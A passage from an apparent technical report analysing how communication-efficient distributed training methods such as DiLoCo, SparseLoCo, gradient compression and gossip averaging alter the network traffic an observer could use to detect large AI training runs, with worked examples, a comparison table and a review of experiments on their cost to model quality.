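The low peak depends on the network. On a 400 Gbit/s link, an unrestricted transfer of the fragment would take about 9 milliseconds. A counter read every second, like Alibaba's, would show this as 3.5 Gbit/s. Douillard and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in peak bandwidth because each exchange carries one-eighth as much data: a fragment has three of the 24 layers in their 1-billion-parameter model. The method reduces the rate that the islands need, but the rate an observer measures also depends on the link and on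 how the software sends the data.

Overlapping also makes the exchanges less simultaneous. Douillard and colleagues tested two islands that received the averaged fragment after different delays, and training tolerated a delay of up to about five steps for the slower island. The islands still exchange the same fragment in the same round, but their bursts need not line up as exactly as in data-parallel training.

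The average data rate also becomes a poor guide to model size. In the simulations, Streaming DiLoCo needed 2.0 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for a model of 1 billion parameters, 1.4 for 10 billion and 1.1 for 100 billion. The requirement fell because Douillard and colleagues assumed longer steps for larger models, which left more time to send each fragment. For data-parallel training, the requirement rose from 222 to 391 Gbit/s over the same range. An observer could still estimate the model's size from the volume of data, as in ordinary training, but would have to add up the data sent over one full cycle of fragments.

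### Fragments of unequal size

How evenly the traffic spreads out depends on where engineers cut the model. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared three ways to cut it. Cutting by layer can leave some steps with no fragment to send and others with a large one, because a model may have fewer layers than the interval has steps. In the team's illustration, with two layers and a five-step interval, the network carries nothing on two of the five steps.

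Each layer consists of several tensors, which are blocks of parameters, so the engineers can divide the parameters at tensor boundaries instead. This provides enough pieces to send something at every step, but the transfers remain uneven because tensors differ greatly in size.

The third method balances the fragments by sorting the tensors from largest to smallest and putting each one into whichever fragment is smallest so far. The largest fragment is then never more than a third larger than it would be under the best possible division. The team found that the choice of method hardly affected the model's quality, and picked balanced fragments because they kept the traffic steadiest.

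The embedding layer, a large table that turns tokens into numbers, had its own fragment under all three methods, and even after balancing, this fragment was much larger than the others. The team used 24 fragments and an interval of 24 steps, so each cycle would contain one noticeably larger transfer. They also tried splitting individual tensors, which would remove most of this difference. This trained about as well, but they left it out of their final experiments because it was complicated to implement and harder to debug.

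If there are as many fragments as steps in the synchronization interval, the islands exchange data at every step. In the worked example, with 100 equal fragments at 4 bits, each island would send about 88 MB every 5 seconds. The traffic between islands would have the same period as in ordinary training, at one four-hundredth of the volume. A sensitive enough instrument could then measure the length of a training step directly, which would not be possible with plain DiLoCo's exchange every 500 seconds.

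### Intervals that vary

The methods so far use a fixed interval, which is often wasteful. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and by Stich's bound, halving the learning rate allows twice the interval for the same drift. Several earlier methods therefore lengthen the interval as the learning rate falls. One of them, the Quadratic Synchronization Rule, sets the interval in proportion to 1/η², so it becomes four times as long when the learning rate halves.

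He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, choose each interval from what happened in the last one. After every exchange, the software calculates how far the islands moved on average and how well their movements agreed. The measure of agreement is

C = M × (length of the average outer gradient)² / (average squared length of the islands' outer gradients).

C equals M if all M islands moved identically, about 1 if their movements were unrelated, and 0 if they canceled out. The software compares C and the islands' drift with their values in earlier rounds at an accepted interval. It tries a longer interval when both look normal and shortens the interval when drift is unusually high or C is unusually low. It also adjusts the outer optimizer, since an outer gradient that covers more steps is larger.

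He et al. trained a 215-million-parameter model on eight workers for 50,000 steps. DiLoCo made 100 exchanges, while AutoLoCo made 73 and reached a slightly lower final loss. Each exchange was the same size, so AutoLoCo should have reduced communication by 27%, and traffic at the network interfaces fell by 26.5%. The extra messages used to choose the intervals totaled less than 3 MB over the whole run. The Quadratic Synchronization Rule needed only 41 exchanges, but its loss was higher than DiLoCo's. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of exchanges fell from 65 to 49.

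In the worked example, a 27% reduction would lengthen the average gap between bursts from 500 to about 685 seconds and lower the average rate to 0.41 Gbit/s. This is small compared with the hundredfold reduction from DiLoCo. The loss of a fixed period matters more to an observer. A method that searches for a constant frequency, as Alibaba's does, would have trouble when the interval changes partway through a record. But the bursts would still be the same size and involve the same participants, so an observer with flow records could still recognize them as a series.

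Shared hardware is another reason to vary the timing. Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, studied machines that train a model and answer users' requests at the same time. In their setup, an exchange between islands took about 8 seconds and could slow any request in progress. They let the software place each exchange 128 to 512 steps after the previous one, and tried to move exchanges into quiet periods.

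Twelftree and colleagues compared each scheduling policy with a schedule that made the same number of exchanges at random times. No policy without a forecast of demand beat random timing. A policy with a simple forecast reduced the share of requests that missed their deadline from 6.5% to 5.1%, and beat random timing in eight of ten trials. The test used only eight islands of one GPU each, all in the same server, so the exchanges would not have crossed a network switch.

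On a larger cluster, a schedule like this would tie the timing of the exchanges to users' demand. With 5-second steps, the exchanges would come 11 to 43 minutes apart. In short runs, Twelftree and colleagues found that the training loss hardly depended on the interval within this range. Operators could therefore adopt irregular timing for ordinary business reasons with little harm to training, so the lack of a steady rhythm is weaker evidence that a workload isn't training.

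The number of islands can also change during a run. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues doubled or halved it at the midpoint, and also raised it gradually from one to eight. The model's quality depended on the total computation, and hardly on when the islands supplied it. Each change would alter the list of participants and the size of the burst. In the worked example, each island would send 30 GB per exchange with four islands and 35 GB with eight.

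### Inside an island, the bursts continue

All these savings apply to traffic between islands. Inside an island, the chips still have to work together at every step in the usual way. Douillard and colleagues note in the original paper that an island can use standard data and model parallelism. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, each of the two islands used full sharding among its own chips. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team describes each of its islands as a scaled-down data-parallel job. If the whole cluster has room for R copies of the model and there are M islands, each island trains R/M copies.

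In a larger version of the worked example, a cluster trains 64 copies of the 10-billion-parameter model, and each copy occupies several servers. In ordinary training, every copy sends 2 × 63/64 × 20 GB, or 39.4 GB, per step. If the engineers divide the cluster into eight islands of eight copies, each copy still sends 35 GB per step within its island, in a 0.7-second burst every 5 seconds. The switches inside the islands carry only 11% less gradient traffic than before.

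Over 100 steps, the 64 copies send 224,000 GB within their islands. The eight islands together send 280 GB to one another, about 0.1% as much, if the copies in each island share the work of sending its outer gradient. An observer at the links between islands would see a hundredfold drop in traffic, but one at the switches inside an island would still see almost exactly the synchronization signature of ordinary training, from a job an eighth of the size.

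The signature disappears from the switches only when an island fits within the scale-up network of one server or rack. Memory limits how large a model can fit there. In ordinary training with Adam, the chips store three numbers for each parameter: its value and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the last synchronized value and the outer optimizer's momentum, which makes five. At 4 bytes per number, a model of 10 billion parameters needs 200 GB instead of 120 GB, and one of 100 billion needs 2 TB instead of 1.2 TB. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this increase on the chips, because they need the extra numbers for only one fragment at a time and the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory. Douillard and colleagues estimate that the chips then need about 2% more memory than in ordinary training for a model of 100 billion parameters.

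A large run would also need many such islands. With eight GPUs per island, a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 islands. The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 islands, with little further improvement beyond eight.

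## Compressed and asynchronous updates and the traffic they produce

Engineers can also exchange smaller messages at every step. If compression cut the gradient traffic of the worked example a hundredfold, each of the eight groups would send 0.35 GB per step instead of 35 GB, in a 7-millisecond burst every 5 seconds. The average would be 0.56 Gbit/s, the same as for DiLoCo with an interval of 100 steps, which sends its traffic in one 0.7-second burst every 500 seconds.

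Compression therefore reduces the volume of traffic but leaves it periodic. A one-minute flow record would contain twelve compressed exchanges, but usually none of DiLoCo's. A counter read every second would show 2.8 Gbit/s in one second out of five and nothing in the others. However, an observer who assumed 16 bits per parameter would conclude from the 0.35 GB sent in each exchange that the model had 100 million parameters, when it has 10 billion.

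### Three ways to shrink a gradient

Quantization sends every number in the gradient, but with fewer bits. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) proposed rounding each number at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original number. Take a gradient of two numbers, 3 and −4, whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. With two levels above zero, the sender may transmit only 0, 2.5 or 5, plus a sign. The 3 lies a fifth of the way from 2.5 to 5, so the sender rounds it up with probability 0.2 and down with probability 0.8. The average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3. Similarly, −4 becomes −5 with probability 0.6 and −2.5 with probability 0.4.

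Compression adds noise to the gradient. In one setting, QSGD needs about 2.8 bits per number instead of 32, while the variance of the gradient at most doubles. Training could then need up to twice as many steps, so although each message is about 11 times smaller, the guaranteed reduction in traffic over the whole run is only 5.7-fold. The most extreme setting would shrink the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model to roughly 0.4 MB, but could increase the variance by a factor of 100,000.

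Sparsification sends only the gradient entries with the largest magnitudes. From the gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7), a sender that keeps two entries transmits 0.9 and −0.7, along with their positions. *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017) describes a version that sends the entries above a threshold and accumulates the others locally until they are large enough to send. The survey *Communication-Efficient Edge AI* (2020) gives this method's compression ratio as 270 to 600, with no loss of accuracy. The survey also describes AdaComp, which adjusts the compression as training proceeds. Such a method would change the size of the traffic bursts but not their period.

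Most of a network's parameters form matrices, and so do their gradients. Low-rank approximation describes such a matrix with fewer numbers. In a matrix with the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9), every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so that row and the multipliers 2, 1 and 3 describe all nine entries with six numbers. The saving grows quickly with size. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-2 approximation, which uses two rows and two sets of multipliers, has only 16,384 numbers. Real gradients don't fit this pattern exactly, so the approximation loses some information.

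*PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) introduced a fast way to compute the lists. Each machine multiplies its gradient matrix by a thin matrix Q that all machines share, and an all-reduce averages the results into a second thin matrix, P. The machines adjust P so that its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. They then multiply their transposed gradients by P, and a second all-reduce averages the results into a new Q. The product of P and the transposed Q approximates the average gradient. The next training step starts from this Q, so the machines don't have to repeat the procedure several times per step.

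### Averaging compressed messages

Combining the machines' compressed messages can offset much of the reduction in traffic. PowerSGD works with an ordinary all-reduce because its thin matrices can be summed directly. With sparsification, each machine usually selects different entries, so the simplest method is an all-gather, in which every machine receives every other machine's message. In a ring, each of M machines then sends M − 1 messages.

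Compressing the 20 GB gradient of the worked example a hundredfold leaves a message of 0.2 GB. An all-reduce multiplies this by 1.75, giving the 0.35 GB above. An all-gather multiplies it by seven, giving 1.4 GB, so the traffic falls only 25-fold. In general, compressing by a factor of c and using an all-gather among M groups reduces the traffic by a factor of 2c/M, so with 200 groups a hundredfold compression would save nothing. QSGD has the same problem, because each machine broadcasts its message to all the others. At 2.8 bits per number the gradient takes up 3.5 GB, and sending it to seven other groups takes 24.5 GB, only 30% less than the uncompressed ring.

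Vogels and colleagues measured how compression changed step time when training a small image classifier on 16 GPUs with a 10 Gbit/s network. A step took 312 milliseconds without compression and 239 with rank-2 PowerSGD. Sending only the largest gradient entries used about as much data per machine as PowerSGD, but a step took 411 milliseconds, longer than without compression. An observer would still find a burst of traffic at every step, but the time between bursts could be shorter or longer, depending on the compressor.

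### How error feedback recovers what compression drops

QSGD's rounding errors average out over time. Other compressors are biased and lose the same kind of information at every step. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example where sending only the sign of each gradient moves a parameter the wrong way. The gradient is 4 in a quarter of the steps and −1 in the rest. It averages 0.25, so training should lower the parameter, but the signs average −0.5, so training on them raises it.

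Error feedback corrects this by having each machine locally store the difference between the update it computed and the one it sent, then add that difference to its next update. Suppose a machine computes changes of 1.0 and 0.4 to two parameters at every step, but can send only the larger number.

| Step | Update plus memory | Sent | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.0 for the first | 0 and 0.4 |
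| 2 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.0 for the first | 0 and 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.2 for the second | 1.0 and 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 and 0.4 | 2.0 for the first | 0 and 0.4 |

Without the memory, the second parameter would never change. After four steps, the machine has sent a total of 4.0 for the first parameter and 1.2 for the second, and it still holds 0.4 for the second in memory. Adding the sent and held amounts gives 4.0 and 1.6, the same totals an uncompressed run would have sent.

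Error feedback eventually sends all the information, though some of it arrives late. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the memory of unsent updates stays bounded. They also proved that if each message captures at least a share δ of the update, measured by squared length, the penalty for the delay becomes negligible after on the order of 1/δ² steps. For a machine that sends the largest 1% of entries, that is at most about 10,000 steps. The proof covers plain SGD and compressors that meet this condition at every step. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback, and introduces a corrected version.

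### SparseLoCo

Sparse messages and long intervals between messages save bandwidth in different ways, so combining them could multiply the savings. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, first tried having DiLoCo's islands send only the largest entries of their outer gradients. High compression badly hurt training, with or without error feedback. The researchers suspect that the outer optimizer's momentum kept repeating the few large entries it received until those entries dominated later updates.

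SparseLoCo replaces the outer momentum with the error-feedback memory. After H local steps, each island multiplies its memory by 0.95 and adds the new outer gradient. It divides the result into chunks of 4,096 values, selects the largest few in each chunk, rounds them to 2 bits each and sends them. It then updates its memory by subtracting the values it sent. All the islands average the messages they receive and apply the average to the shared model.

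The memory can replace momentum because both accumulate past updates. If a parameter's outer gradient stays at 0.08 and the island does not send it, the memory grows to 0.08, then 0.156, then 0.228. When the island sends the value, the update covers several rounds. Sarfi and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each island its own momentum and deleting the largest quarter of it after every exchange. Model quality hardly changed, and each island's momentum still pointed in much the same direction as DiLoCo's shared momentum.

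In such small messages, the positions of the values take up more space than the values. A position in a chunk of 4,096 needs 12 bits if written directly, six times as many as the value. Sarfi and colleagues designed a code that reduces this to 6.6 bits when the island sends 128 values per chunk, or about 3% of the total. Each value and its position then take 8.6 bits together. For their 512-million-parameter model, this gives 17.2 MB per message, which matches the size they report.

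The comparison also includes DeMo, a 2024 method that sends a small compressed update at every step. The totals below are the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges, and they exclude any extra copies that an all-reduce or all-gather adds.

| Method | Message | Exchanges | Total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8 bits | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
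| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

DeMo sends less than a third as much data as DiLoCo but communicates fifteen times as often. An observer looking for periodic traffic would recognize DeMo more easily, as long as the instruments can detect a 10 MB message.

These figures are for an interval of 15 steps. In the worked example, SparseLoCo with the same settings would produce a 0.34 GB message every 75 seconds. With an all-gather, each island would send 2.35 GB per exchange, an average of 0.25 Gbit/s. Lengthening the interval reduces average traffic less than proportionally, because an outer gradient that covers more steps has more entries worth sending. With an interval of 100 steps and eight workers, SparseLoCo had to send at least an eighth of the entries to beat DiLoCo. With those settings, the interval in the worked example would be almost seven times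 as long, but average traffic would fall only by about half, to 0.11 Gbit/s.

Islands can exchange messages through cloud storage instead of sending them directly. When Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo over the internet, each participant uploaded its compressed outer gradient to its own folder at a cloud storage provider, and the others downloaded it from there. Flow records of such a run would show each island exchanging data with a storage service that millions of other customers use. Each island uploads one message per round and downloads one from every other island, so with eight islands its incoming traffic is seven times its outgoing traffic.

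### Updates that do not wait

Every method so far makes the machines wait for one another at some point. Asynchronous training removes this wait. In its classic form, a central machine called a parameter server holds the shared model. Each worker fetches the parameters, computes a gradient and sends it back, and the server applies it immediately. As *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters* (2017) explains, the server uses a lock so that it processes only one gradient at a time. In *HOGWILD!* (2011), Niu, Recht and colleagues removed the lock and let processors in a single machine overwrite one another's changes in shared memory, which produces no network traffic. They proved that this overwriting does little harm when each update changes only a few parameters.

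Asynchrony makes updates stale. An update's staleness is the number of updates the shared model has received since the version the worker used to compute it. If eight workers of equal speed take turns, each update has a staleness of seven.

Gradients computed from old parameter values can push a parameter past its best value. Suppose a parameter starts at 1, its best value is 0, its gradient equals its current value, and the learning rate is 0.5. A single machine would move it to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If two machines take turns updating it and both start from 1, each subtracts 0.5, so the parameter goes to 0.5 and then to 0. The first machine computed its next gradient when the parameter was 0.5, so it subtracts another 0.25 and moves the parameter to −0.25.

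In the worked example, each group would send a 20 GB gradient to the server and fetch 20 GB of parameters at every step. The server would have to receive 256 Gbit/s on average and send at the same rate. Each group would still communicate about every 5 seconds, but nothing would keep the groups aligned. If one group's step took 5.0 seconds and another's took 5.1, they would be half a cycle apart after 25 steps. An observer at one group's network card would see traffic bursts at a clear, regular interval, while an observer at the server would see overlapping transfers most of the time.

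In *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) had each worker take many local steps and update the shared model as soon as it finished. The simple version of this asynchronous method needed more updates than synchronous local SGD to reach the same quality, mainly because momentum kept pushing the model in directions based on stale updates. Liu and colleagues then changed the momentum less often and gave slower workers fewer local steps. The revised method matched synchronous local SGD per update and took less time in tests on models with up to 150 million parameters.

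In the worked example, with an interval of 100 steps, the server would exchange updates with one island at a time, about once a minute, instead of with all eight at once every 500 seconds. Giving slower islands fewer steps would partly restore regularity. An island whose steps take 10 seconds instead of 5 would do 50 steps between exchanges, so it would also communicate every 500 seconds, though at a different moment from the others.

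### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system that Google built mainly to survive hardware failures. In ordinary data-parallel training, a failure in one chip stops the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners and connects them to a central synchronizer called the syncer. The learners do not normally communicate with one another, so when one fails, the rest continue.

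Each learner trains without pause. After every step, it sends the syncer a short report of how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment of the model. The syncer holds the shared parameters and the outer optimizer's state. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer collects that fragment from the learners, merges their versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. A learner that receives a fragment overwrites its own copy and continues training.

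The syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which the team set to one in most experiments. It then uses any spare time to wait for more reports, a period the paper calls the grace window. The team allowed two training steps for a complete exchange, which would be 10 seconds in the worked example. If the quorum formed after 1 second and merging took 2, 7 seconds would be left, and the syncer could spend part of that time waiting for slower learners. In the experiments, the grace window could last up to one step.

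Learners that have done more work count for more. The syncer gives each one the weight

tokens × (tokens / steps).

A learner that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24 million. One that fell behind and processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps gets a weight of 12 million. One that lost half its chips and needed 24 steps to process 12 million tokens gets a weight of only 6 million, because its smaller batches produced noisier gradients.

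For most of the model, the syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately. The team found that different learners' outer gradients are almost perpendicular, so their plain average gets shorter as learners are added. With eight perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average is about a third as long as each of them. The engineers would therefore have to retune the outer optimizer whenever the number of learners changed. Averaging the lengths separately avoids this.

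The paper states that the method never applies a stale gradient, which is true in the sense that each learner computes its gradients from its own current parameters. But a learner that missed several exchanges still contributes parameters that came from an old version of the model, and the team acknowledges that recovering learners return with stale parameters. The system limits this staleness by requiring a learner that has been absent too long to first copy a recent model and optimizer state from a healthy learner.

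An observer would see transfers between each learner and a hub instead of an all-reduce between islands. The traffic can still be periodic. With the team's 24 fragments and 24-step interval, each learner sends one fragment and receives another at every step. In the worked example, a fragment at 16 bits per value is about 0.83 GB, and each learner would send and receive that amount every 5 seconds, an average of 1.3 Gbit/s in each direction.

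The all-reduce moves to the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors without AI chips. The syncer has as many parts as there are learners, and these parts use the all-reduce to combine the learners' versions of each fragment. Sending the values at 4 bits instead of 16 hardly affected the model's quality, but 2 bits ruined it. At 4 bits, each part of the syncer in the worked example would send 0.36 GB every 5 seconds, almost the same traffic as with the hundredfold compression at the start of this section. A provider that monitored only its AI chips would miss this signal, because it would appear on servers that seem to be doing general-purpose computing.

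The quorum and the grace window determine how simultaneous the exchanges are. The team tested eight learners on two generations of chips. The slowest learners were naturally 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight, the faster learners sat idle. With a quorum of one and no grace window, it mostly merged one learner at a time. With the window, it merged several learners in each round without making any of them wait. The model was clearly worse without the window. Engineers therefore have a reason to keep the exchanges loosely grouped, which preserves some of the concurrency an observer would look for.

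When one machine fails in data-parallel training, the traffic of all the machines stops together, which is strong evidence that they belong to one job. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the failed learner's traffic stops. When the learner returns, it copies the model and the optimizer's two running averages from another learner. In the worked example, this copy is 30 billion numbers, or 60 GB at 16 bits each. The transfer would link the two learners directly in the flow records.

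### Averaging with a few partners

Gossip methods do without both the hub and the full all-reduce. Each machine averages with a few partners, often just one, and picks new partners for the next exchange. Suppose four machines hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose average is 4. If the first pairs are 1 with 5 and 3 with 7, the machines hold 3, 5, 3 and 5 afterwards, and pairing each 3 with a 5 brings them all to 4. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) give the general rule. One round of random pairing leaves an expected fraction

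(M − 2) / (2(M − 1))

of the squared distance from the average. For eight machines this is 43%, so five rounds reduce the squared distance to about 1.4% if the machines do not train in between. In practice they do, so their copies of the model never agree completely.

*NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to DiLoCo. Every 50 steps, it pairs the islands at random. Partners average their outer gradients, and an extra term in the momentum rule pulls their parameters toward each other. If the model is split across several machines as a pipeline, the software also changes the route at every step, so a machine may pass its results to any copy of the next stage. Each part of the model then learns from the data of many copies, which should help keep the copies similar.

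Kolehmainen and colleagues argue that gossip greatly reduces communication because the data sent in a full exchange grows with the square of the number of participants. This does not apply to a ring all-reduce, where each participant sends nearly the same amount however many take part. In the worked example, a NoLoCo island would send its partner 20 GB of outer gradients and 20 GB of parameters every 250 seconds, an average of 1.28 Gbit/s. That is more than twice as much as DiLoCo with an interval of 100 steps. Koneputugodage and colleagues attribute the advantage of gossip mainly to shorter waits and easier recovery from failures, since an efficient all-reduce needs at most about twice the bandwidth of pairwise averaging.

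Kolehmainen and colleagues report that NoLoCo was much faster than DiLoCo on a slow network. On 32 GPUs with 100 Mbit/s links, NoLoCo averaged 15.3 seconds per step and DiLoCo averaged 61.8. At 100 Gbit/s the two were almost equal. But the ring formula predicts that DiLoCo's exchange should add only about 8 seconds per step on the slow links, even at 32 bits per parameter. Either several GPUs shared a link or the all-reduce was inefficient, so a better DiLoCo setup would probably narrow the gap.

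Gossip changes who communicates with whom. In the worked example, a tool like Huawei's, which groups any GPUs that exchange data into one job, would find four separate jobs of two islands each after one exchange. After two exchanges, there is a 46% chance that the pairs link all eight islands into one job, and each further exchange makes this more likely. An observer could therefore reconstruct the whole group by keeping longer records, but would be misled by expecting fixed partners. With NoLoCo's random pipeline routes, the islands would exchange data at every step, so even a short record would probably link them.

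*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage et al., ICML 2026) splits each exchange into two parts. The first part averages the islands' parameters while they train on the next round, so no island waits for it. The second part averages the latest outer gradients, and the islands pause for it. Each part can use random pairs of islands or all of them, and the second part is optional.

The first part avoids staleness in the usual sense, because each island starts the next round from its own newest parameters rather than an old shared version. But the islands start from slightly different points, which adds noise. In a simplified analysis, the bound on the squared distance between islands is twice DiLoCo's when the first part averages over all islands and the second is omitted. The distances measured in training were roughly twice DiLoCo's.

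This variant still uses an all-reduce, although its name suggests gossip. The all-reduce has a whole round to finish, so in the worked example the 35 GB could spread over 500 seconds at a steady 0.56 Gbit/s, and the burst could disappear. As with Streaming DiLoCo, this depends on how the software sends the data.

### The methods compared

The table applies each method to the eight groups of the worked example, with a constant training step of 5 seconds. Entries marked M come from measurements on other systems, and the rest are derived. Few entries are marked M because researchers usually report how much data a method sends but rarely record its traffic over time. Volumes count only data that a group or island sends to others or to a hub.

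| Method | Period | Peak rate | Sent per group per day | Concurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 5 seconds; regular peaks at Alibaba (M) | 400 Gbit/s | 605 TB | All eight; matching network cards peak together at Alibaba (M) |
| Local SGD, H = 20 | 100 seconds | 400 Gbit/s | 30 TB | All eight |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 500 seconds | 400 Gbit/s | 6 TB | All eight |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 20 fragments, 4 bits | 25 seconds | 0.7 Gbit/s if spread over one step | 1.5 TB | All eight, loosely aligned |
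| AutoLoCo | About 685 seconds, varying | 400 Gbit/s | 4.4 TB; 26.5% less than DiLoCo in a test (M) | All eight |
| DiLoCo timed to users' demand | 11 to 43 minutes, varying | 400 Gbit/s | 1.2 to 4.7 TB | All eight |
| QSGD, 2.8 bits | 5 seconds | 400 Gbit/s | 423 TB | All eight |
| Largest entries only, hundredfold | 5 seconds; steps 32% longer in a test (M) | 400 Gbit/s | 24 TB | All eight |
| PowerSGD, hundredfold | 5 seconds; steps 23% shorter in a test (M) | 400 Gbit/s | 6 TB; 136 times less data in a test at rank 2 (M) | All eight |
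| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3% of entries | 75 seconds | 400 Gbit/s | 2.7 TB | All eight |
| Asynchronous parameter server | 5 seconds for each group | 400 Gbit/s | 346 TB | Each group separately with the hub |
| Asynchronous local SGD, H = 100 | 500 seconds for each island | 400 Gbit/s | 3.5 TB | Each island separately with the hub |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 fragments, 16 bits | 5 seconds | 1.3 Gbit/s if spread over one step | 14 TB | Several learners with the hub in each round (M) |
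| NoLoCo, H = 50 | 250 seconds | 400 Gbit/s | 14 TB | Four random pairs |
| Factored Gossip DiLoCo, overlapped averaging only, H = 100 | 500 seconds | 0.56 Gbit/s if spread over the round | 6 TB | All eight |

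## Controlled experiments on the cost to training

A provider will see the altered traffic often only if the methods that produce it are practical for ordinary developers. These methods can make training more demanding in four ways. A run may need more text or computation to reach the same quality, its chips may sit idle while they wait for an exchange or a repair, each chip may need more memory, and engineers may need time and computing power to find settings that work. A method can reduce one of these demands while increasing another, and several of the methods here reduce idle time but require some extra computation.

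Most experiments measure quality by the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A lower loss is better. Some papers give the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

### What makes a comparison fair

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), an open-source reproduction of DiLoCo, compares three ways of training a model of 150 million parameters for 88,000 steps. A single worker reached a perplexity of 16.17. Eight DiLoCo workers that synchronized every 500 steps reached 13.73, but together they processed eight times as much text. Data-parallel training on as much text as the eight workers reached 13.68, so DiLoCo was very slightly worse at equal computation.

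Two training runs can use the same amount of computation but take different amounts of time. In the original DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues also gave a single worker eight times as many updates. It reached a better perplexity than DiLoCo with eight islands but took eight times as long, so a developer with a deadline might still prefer DiLoCo.

The batch size can also distort a comparison. If the amount of text is fixed, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) found that the loss of data-parallel training rises quickly when the batch gets too large, while DiLoCo's hardly changes. A test that used one large batch for both methods would therefore favor DiLoCo. A fair test finds the best batch size and learning rate for each method separately, then compares the best results.

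Even then, the right baseline isn't obvious. The original DiLoCo experiments suggested that the outer optimizer helps even a single island, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with one island beat data-parallel training at every model size they tried. A developer with a fast network could therefore get this benefit without splitting the run. Measured against such a run, the loss in performance from splitting is larger than the usual comparison with data-parallel training suggests.

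### How the gap changes with model size

The study by Charles and colleagues is the most careful of these comparisons. They trained models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four or eight islands and a synchronization interval of 30 steps. Up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best settings for both DiLoCo and data-parallel training. At 4 and 10 billion, where a search would have taken too much compute, they predicted the settings from the smaller models. The table gives the difference in final loss from data-parallel training, so a negative number means DiLoCo had the lower loss.

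| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 island | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

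Closing even these small gaps in loss takes a lot of computation. In the data-parallel runs, the loss fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters and the amount of text grew along with N. On that curve, making up the 1.1% gap for eight islands at 2.4 billion parameters takes a model about 12% larger and 12% more text, or about 25% more computation. Four islands need about 6% more at that size. At 35 million parameters, eight islands would have needed more than twice the computation. If the baseline is DiLoCo with one island, the extra computation for eight islands at 2.4 billion parameters rises from about a quarter to more than a third.

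Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow. This holds for every number of islands they tested up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence is weaker for larger models. They fitted a separate curve to the losses for each number of islands. The curves imply that four islands should match data-parallel training at around 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion. In the actual runs, the loss with four islands was about 0.3% higher than with data-parallel training at both sizes, a gap no smaller than at 2.4 billion. (The paper reports a gap of 0.18% at 4 billion, but the losses it lists, 2.230 and 2.224, give 0.27%.) These runs used predicted settings that may not have been the best ones, so tuning could explain why the gap did not shrink. The curves also imply that eight islands should match data-parallel training at roughly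 10 billion parameters, but the study has no run to check that.

The case is much stronger with two islands, and a second set of experiments supports it. In the Streaming DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on two islands, with 4-bit messages and exchanges that overlapped with training. When the islands synchronized every 100 steps, the loss was 3.56 against 3.51 for data-parallel training at 35 million parameters, 2.50 against 2.49 at 1 billion, and 2.26 against 2.25 at 4 billion. The differences at the two larger sizes are close to the rounding of the published figures. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on two islands scored 59.0%, against 59.6% for the data-parallel model.

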